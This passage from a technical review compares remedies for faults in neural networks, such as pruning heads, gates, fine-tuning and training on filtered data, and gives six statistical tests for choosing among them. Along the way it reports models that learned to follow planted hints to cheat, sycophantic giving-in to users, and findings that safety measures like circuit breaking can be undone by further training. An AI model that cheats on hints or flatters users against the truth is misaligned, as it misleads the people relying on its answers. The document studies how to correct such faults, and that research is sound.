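Retraining on filtered data removes the cause of the misbehaviour but requires repeating the whole training run. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document with two or more suspicious terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that contained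 such terms. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Corrections applied after training lasted less than a tenth as long. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that fine-tunes a model to scramble its internal activity on dangerous subjects.

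By contrast, only eight examples revived Perl, although the two studies tested different abilities and measured recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large amount in absolute terms. They think getting good training data may be the greater obstacle to recovery, since the source of their biology texts and test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering a fact out of the training data doesn't stop a model from using it when it appears in the prompt. The filtered models did well on questions accompanied by a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking made them fail these questions too. The two methods therefore complement each other, though no combination withstood every attack.

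Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for habits, which limits its use against misbehaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. These models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, which a filter can remove, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can arise from many sources.

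Following a hint is a habit of this kind. The original gpt-oss-20b did it on 26.1% of the questions before anyone had trained it to cheat, and after training on only 2,000 examples it did so most of the time. Retraining on cleaner data would be very expensive, and there is little evidence that the fix would last. Training the model to recover from its own bad beginnings is much cheaper and has better evidence behind it, at least for gpt-oss-20b.

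## Tests that show which remedy fits

The best remedy was pruning in some of the eight cases, further training or a new network component in others, and doing nothing in one. The studies used different models and measures, so the rows below can't be ranked against each other.

| Fault | Remedies tried | What worked | Side effects | Data and computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that lower accuracy on one task | Pruning up to three heads | Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task | Not measured on other tasks | 374 to 2,000 labelled examples, no training |
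| A head that suppresses copied words | Switching it off | Keeping it | Slightly worse predictions on ordinary text without it | A sample of ordinary text, no training |
| Biased answers | Pruning neurons; fine-tuning all weights or up to 30 heads | Full fine-tuning gained most accuracy, pruning less | Pruning made one model worse on ordinary text; tuned heads let more wrong answers through | 10 to 400 examples for pruning, 9,430 to 393,000 for full fine-tuning |
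| Misleading cues in classifiers | Retraining the last layer; deleting features; new pooling | All three, to different degrees | Lower accuracy where the cue usually holds | A few hundred balanced pictures, or a person's judgement of 67 features |
| Outlier tokens in vision transformers | Zeroing neurons; registers; fine-tuning | Registers and fine-tuning | Zeroing cost one model 15.7 points of accuracy | From no training at all to a full training run |
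| Attention sinks | Zeroing activations; editing one neuron; gates | Gates from the start of training; the neuron edit for repeated words | Zeroing ruined the models; gates added late lowered scores | None for the neuron edit, a full training run for gates |
| Weak late layers | Removing layers; scaling; growing the model | Removal with brief retraining, to save computation; growing | Worse arithmetic after removal | 164 to 328 million tokens after removal, a new training run for growing |
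| Misbehaviour learned in training | Fine-tuning; reinforcement learning; pruning weights; distillation; filtered data | Reinforcement learning for habits, filtering for knowledge | Pruning led one model to refuse harmless questions | 500 to 1,000 examples for reinforcement learning, a full training run for filtering |

Pruning worked well where only one narrow task mattered and failed badly where the rest of the network depended on the component. A developer who finds a new fault can use six tests to narrow down the choice of remedy.

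### Test 1: Is the net benefit negative on users' inputs?

The developer runs the same held-out questions through the model with and without the component and counts the answers that change. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, removal fixes 60 wrong answers and breaks 30 right ones. Accuracy rises by 3.0 percentage points. With f answers fixed, b broken and n questions in all, the standard error of the gain is

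√(f + b − (f − b)²/n) / n = √(90 − 0.9) / 1,000 = 0.0094

or 0.94 points. Two standard errors either way give a range of 1.1 to 4.9 points, so the gain is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

The developer should compare the models question by question. If the developer knew only that accuracy rose from 70% to 73% and treated the two runs as separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.0 points, and the 3-point gain could easily be luck.

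In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used a paired test of this kind to measure how often models drop a right answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In the OLMo-2 family, this happened on 33% of questions before assistant training and 43% after it. The difference was significant when they read the answer from the scores of the option letters (p = 0.04), but not when the models wrote their answers (p = 0.21). Developers should therefore score answers in the form users will see.

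The test questions also have to match what users ask. Suppose that half of the 1,000 questions were arithmetic, where removal fixed 50 answers and broke 5, and half were about a text, where it fixed 10 and broke 25. Removal then raises accuracy by 9.0 points on arithmetic and lowers it by 3.0 points on reading. If only 10% of users' questions are arithmetic, the expected change is 0.1 × 9.0 − 0.9 × 3.0 = −1.8 points. Removal raises overall accuracy only if arithmetic makes up more than a quarter of users' questions.

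A clearly negative net benefit makes pruning a candidate. A positive one rules pruning out, but a gate or fine-tuning may still help. If the result is unclear, the developer needs more test questions. If the share of changed answers stays the same, a one-point gain reaches two standard errors at about 3,600 questions.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

This calculation assumes that the developer chose the component beforehand. Nguyen and colleagues searched for harmful heads by comparing all 175 sets of one to three heads out of ten (10 + 45 + 120). Luck will make some sets look better than they are, and picking the highest score favours those sets.

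If all 175 removals were useless and their measured gains were independent, the largest measured gain would still average about 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is about 2.5 points on 1,000 questions, almost the whole gain in the example. On 374 questions, the size of the smallest discovery set in that study, it would be about 4.2 points. The effect is reduced because sets that share heads give similar results, but increased because the ten heads were themselves the best of several hundred.

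The best set's measured gain is still exaggerated when some removals do help. Suppose the true gains of the 175 sets have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.94 points. The best set will then show a gain of about 3.7 points on average, but only 53% of that (1/(1 + 0.94²)), or 2.0 points, is real. Testing the chosen set on fresh questions gives an unbiased estimate of its gain, which is why Nguyen and colleagues kept their final test examples out of the search.

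Held-out data correct the estimated gain, but they don't show whether another search would pick the same heads. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave every head in four Llama 3 models an adjustable multiplier between 0 and 1 and trained only these multipliers, which takes minutes. They trained once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A head counts as interfering if its multiplier stays low despite the push towards 1.

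The researchers repeated this ten times for each model on grammar, common-sense questions and mathematics. Depending on the model and task, between 14% and 59% of heads interfered in at least one run, but no more than 1.3% interfered in all ten. They conclude that the same head can help or harm depending on which others are active. A set of heads from a single run may still be worth pruning together, but some of them may not be harmful by themselves.

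The developer also needs a random control. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes one for a model with 576 heads. The model replied sycophantically, giving in to the user, 43% of the time with 32 selected heads switched off and 59% of the time with 32 random heads off.

### Test 2: Does the model need what the component does?

To test a component, a developer can set its output to zero, replace it with its average, or move it to a place where it does no harm. A developer who plans to remove several components should test them together, because self-repair can hide the importance of each one. To pass, a replacement must remove the fault as well as preserve the model's accuracy. Averaging the massive activations behind attention sinks, for instance, preserves accuracy but leaves the sinks in place.

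| Zeroing | Averaging | Moving | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | – | – | Pruning |
| Does damage | Passes | – | A fixed vector in place of the output |
| Does damage | Fails | Passes | An extra token or another new place for the function |
| Does damage | Fails | Fails | A gate or fine-tuning |

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the function has moved along with the output. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers of DINOv2 to an extra token, they trained classifiers to name the object in the picture from a single token. The classifiers reached 84.5% accuracy from the extra token, the same as from an outlier before the move, compared with 73.3% from an ordinary patch in the middle of the picture. The information about the whole picture had evidently moved too.

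The move had a side effect in at least one test. When the researchers used OpenCLIP's attention maps to separate objects from backgrounds, the overlap with the correct regions rose from 34.7% to 40.0%, but the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. A developer should decide which measure matters before running the test.

### Test 3: Can harm and help be separated by input?

In the example with arithmetic and reading, removal fixes 60 answers and breaks 30. A gate that switches the component off only for arithmetic fixes 50 and breaks 5, so accuracy rises by 4.5 points instead of 3.0. In general, if a gate acts on a share r of the questions where removal helps and a share s of those where it harms, the net number of answers gained is

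60r − 30s

Full removal gives 30. A gate that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of question has r = s and never does better than full removal.

A component's harmful effects can be hard to separate from its useful ones. Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma-2-2b's attention to the hint "I think the answer is X" to a tenth of its original level. This removed 75% of the switches to a wrong answer that the hint had caused, but also 76% of the accuracy gained when the hint was right. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 85% and 60%. Reducing attention to hints mostly makes a model ignore them, whether they are right or wrong.

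They also found that low confidence in the answer without the hint moderately predicted that a model would give in. Given one question where the model gave in and one where it didn't, confidence ranked them correctly 69% of the time. But artificially raising the model's confidence didn't reliably help. On problems the model could work out for itself, letting it reason first helped more, and this doesn't require changing the weights. In Tulu-3-8B, an open assistant model, reasoning first cut the rate of giving in from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions.

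Fine-tuning can teach the distinction if the examples contain both cases. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, studied models that abandon right answers when a user asks "Are you sure?" They trained models to stand by right answers and correct wrong ones. For Llama-2-13B they compared training all 13 billion weights with training only the 64 heads that contributed most to the fault, which contain 168 million:

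| Llama-2-13B | Right answers kept when challenged | School arithmetic | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.9% | 33.9% | 23.2% |
| All weights trained | 84.1% | 25.3% | 18.3% |
| 64 selected heads trained | 86.7% | 35.5% | 20.7% |

Training 64 random heads also raised the share of right answers kept to 74.1%, about four fifths of the full improvement, so most of the benefit came from the training examples and the rest from the choice of heads. The model may have kept its arithmetic ability because fewer weights could change. LoRA, which trains small added matrices throughout the network, preserved that ability equally well.

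Chen and colleagues also switched off the heads most involved in the fault. Accuracy after a challenge rose from 30% to at most 44%, compared with 47.6% when they trained 64 such heads, so fine-tuning worked better for this fault.

### How often tasks share components

Whether removing components spares other tasks depends on how many components the tasks share. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this overlap between circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a task. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated the importance of every component. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the examples.

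They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 held-out examples per task:

specificity gap = (drop in accuracy without the task's own circuit) − (average drop without another task's circuit)

A large gap means that a circuit matters mainly for its own task. Li and Subramani used two methods of estimating importance and two sizes of component:

| | Heads and whole MLP blocks | Single neurons |
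|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap | 0.7 or 5.4 points | 29.4 or 26.8 points |
| Share of a typical example's components that belong to the task's circuit | 89% or 78% | 4% or 5% |

Removing another task's circuit of attention heads or whole blocks hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but different examples of the same task mostly used different neurons. A developer who chooses neurons from a few examples may therefore miss most of the neurons that matter for the next example.

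The method used to choose components had a surprisingly large effect on which ones were chosen. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks shared 56%. Researchers should check claims that a component belongs to a task by removing the component.

The study looked for components that tasks need, so it gives only indirect evidence about harmful ones. The overlap comes largely from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were whole MLP blocks, so pruning single heads may be safer than these averages suggest. Addition was an exception, since removing the components found only in its circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Even so, the developer should assume that a removal affects other tasks until tests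 show otherwise.

### Test 4: Does the effect survive further training?

The developer trains the corrected model on the kind of data that later users are likely to add, then on examples of the fault. If the fault comes back no faster than a control model learns it, a correction that takes little compute is enough. If it comes back much faster, that favours distilling the model into fresh weights or, when the fault is unwanted knowledge, retraining on filtered data.

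Pruning needs an extra check because further training can undo it. If the developer removes a head by setting only its share of the output matrix to zero, the head still computes its old result, and those weights can grow again. Keeping the head's output fixed at zero during training prevents this, although other heads may learn to do what the removed head did.

Further training can also complete a correction that seemed to have failed, as it did after GRPO on Qwen3-4B. When He and colleagues trained the resulting model on 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples, it followed planted hints 5.2% of the time, down from 74.8%, and its accuracy without hints doubled to 50.8%. If a developer already plans more training, the correction is better judged on the final model.

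### Test 5: Does the fault return in a new training run?

A developer can train the same design again on the same data from new random weights. If the fault doesn't appear, it was probably an accident of the first run, and using the new model is enough. If the fault returns, the cause is probably the data, the training method or the architecture, and changing one of them at a time shows which.

One new run isn't conclusive. A fault that appears by chance in half of all runs will appear in three consecutive runs one time in eight. The developer also has to look for the faulty behaviour rather than the same component. In the toy model with two conflicting tasks, every run reaches the same compromise, but two times out of three the head that produces it is different from the one in the previous run.

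Repeating only the last stage of training takes much less compute and can show whether the fault came from an earlier stage. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, before any assistant training, on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints. In chat format, the model then followed wrong hints at least as often as one trained on 939,000 examples. It also answered fewer questions correctly without hints, which may have made it easier to mislead. But resetting eight attention heads that the researchers had found in Meta's own assistant version undid 54% to 73% of the switches to the hinted answer, compared with at most 3% for random heads.

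The mechanism was therefore already there, and removing flattery from the assistant examples wouldn't have prevented the fault. Later training can still change the mechanism's strength. A final stage of reinforcement learning made models more responsive to hints in 12 of 13 comparisons, and Meta's assistant was less responsive than another group's assistant built on the same Llama model.

When the fault comes from particular examples, correcting them may work better than deleting them. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes an experiment by Engels and Nanda on a Gemini model with three unwanted traits. For two of them, replacing the answers to a small set of prompts with another model's answers removed the trait, whereas deleting the prompts did almost nothing. Correct answers teach the model what to do instead, while after deletion it still applies what it learned elsewhere.

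Retraining a large language model from scratch may cost more than the fault does. The usual substitute is a smaller model of the same design, but self-repair and outlier tokens both vary with model size, so the smaller model may behave differently.

### Test 6: What does each remedy cost over the model's life?

A remedy has a one-off cost, and some remedies also make each answer more expensive. For a model that will give N answers,

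net saving = N × (value of errors avoided per answer − extra running cost per answer) − one-off cost

The figures below are invented for illustration. In this example, a wrong answer costs 1 cent and the gate adds 2 cents to the cost of generating 1,000 answers.

| Remedy | One-off cost | Errors avoided per 1,000 answers | Saving per 1,000 answers | Cheapest choice for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | $200 | 30 | $0.30 | 0.7 to 6 million answers |
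| Gate | $1,000 | 45 | $0.43 | 6 to 57 million answers |
| Fine-tuning | $5,000 | 50 | $0.50 | 57 million to 20 billion answers |
| New architecture | $2 million | 60 | $0.60 | More than 20 billion answers |

Leaving the fault alone is cheapest below 700,000 answers. If a wrong answer costs a dollar, the new architecture pays off after about 200 million answers instead of 20 billion. It pays off sooner if the developer is about to train a new model anyway, because the only extra cost is then designing and testing the change.

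The developer should also count how often the work has to be repeated. Pruning influential neurons is quick, but it needs a new search for every task and whenever the weights change, whereas training examples can be reused for the next model. The gain from pruning also varies. When Ali and colleagues tried pruning on a reasoning test in eight languages, accuracy rose by 6.2 points in Italian and not at all in Thai.

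### When the tests disagree

A method can lower a model's fault rate while ruining its accuracy. In the experiments with planted hints, gradient ascent cut the rate at which Qwen3-4B followed the hints to 0.6%, the lowest of any method, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly. Reinforcement learning after a short phase of fine-tuning reached a rate of 1.3% with 41.6% accuracy, and PEARL reached 1.6% with 48.1% accuracy. The developer should first set a minimum accuracy, then compare fault rates only among the models that meet it.

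Tests of net benefit and durability can also favor different remedies. Pruning may give the best result now but fail after the next round of training, while retraining may last but cost too much. In that case, a developer can prune now and change the data or the architecture in the next planned training run. If an estimated circuit links a component to many tasks but removing it harms none of them in a large test, the removal test is better evidence than the circuit, though only for the tasks tested.

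If the evidence stays mixed, it is sensible to start with a change that can be switched off, such as a gate or a test-time register, and to run the old and new versions on the same inputs. Publishing the weights makes the change irreversible, because other people will keep copies and build on them. Deleting the old weights or training a successor on the changed model's answers also makes the change hard to undo.

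Once a developer has looked at the held-out results and gone back to pick another component, the held-out questions are no longer an independent test. The developer needs new questions to check whether the final choice works.
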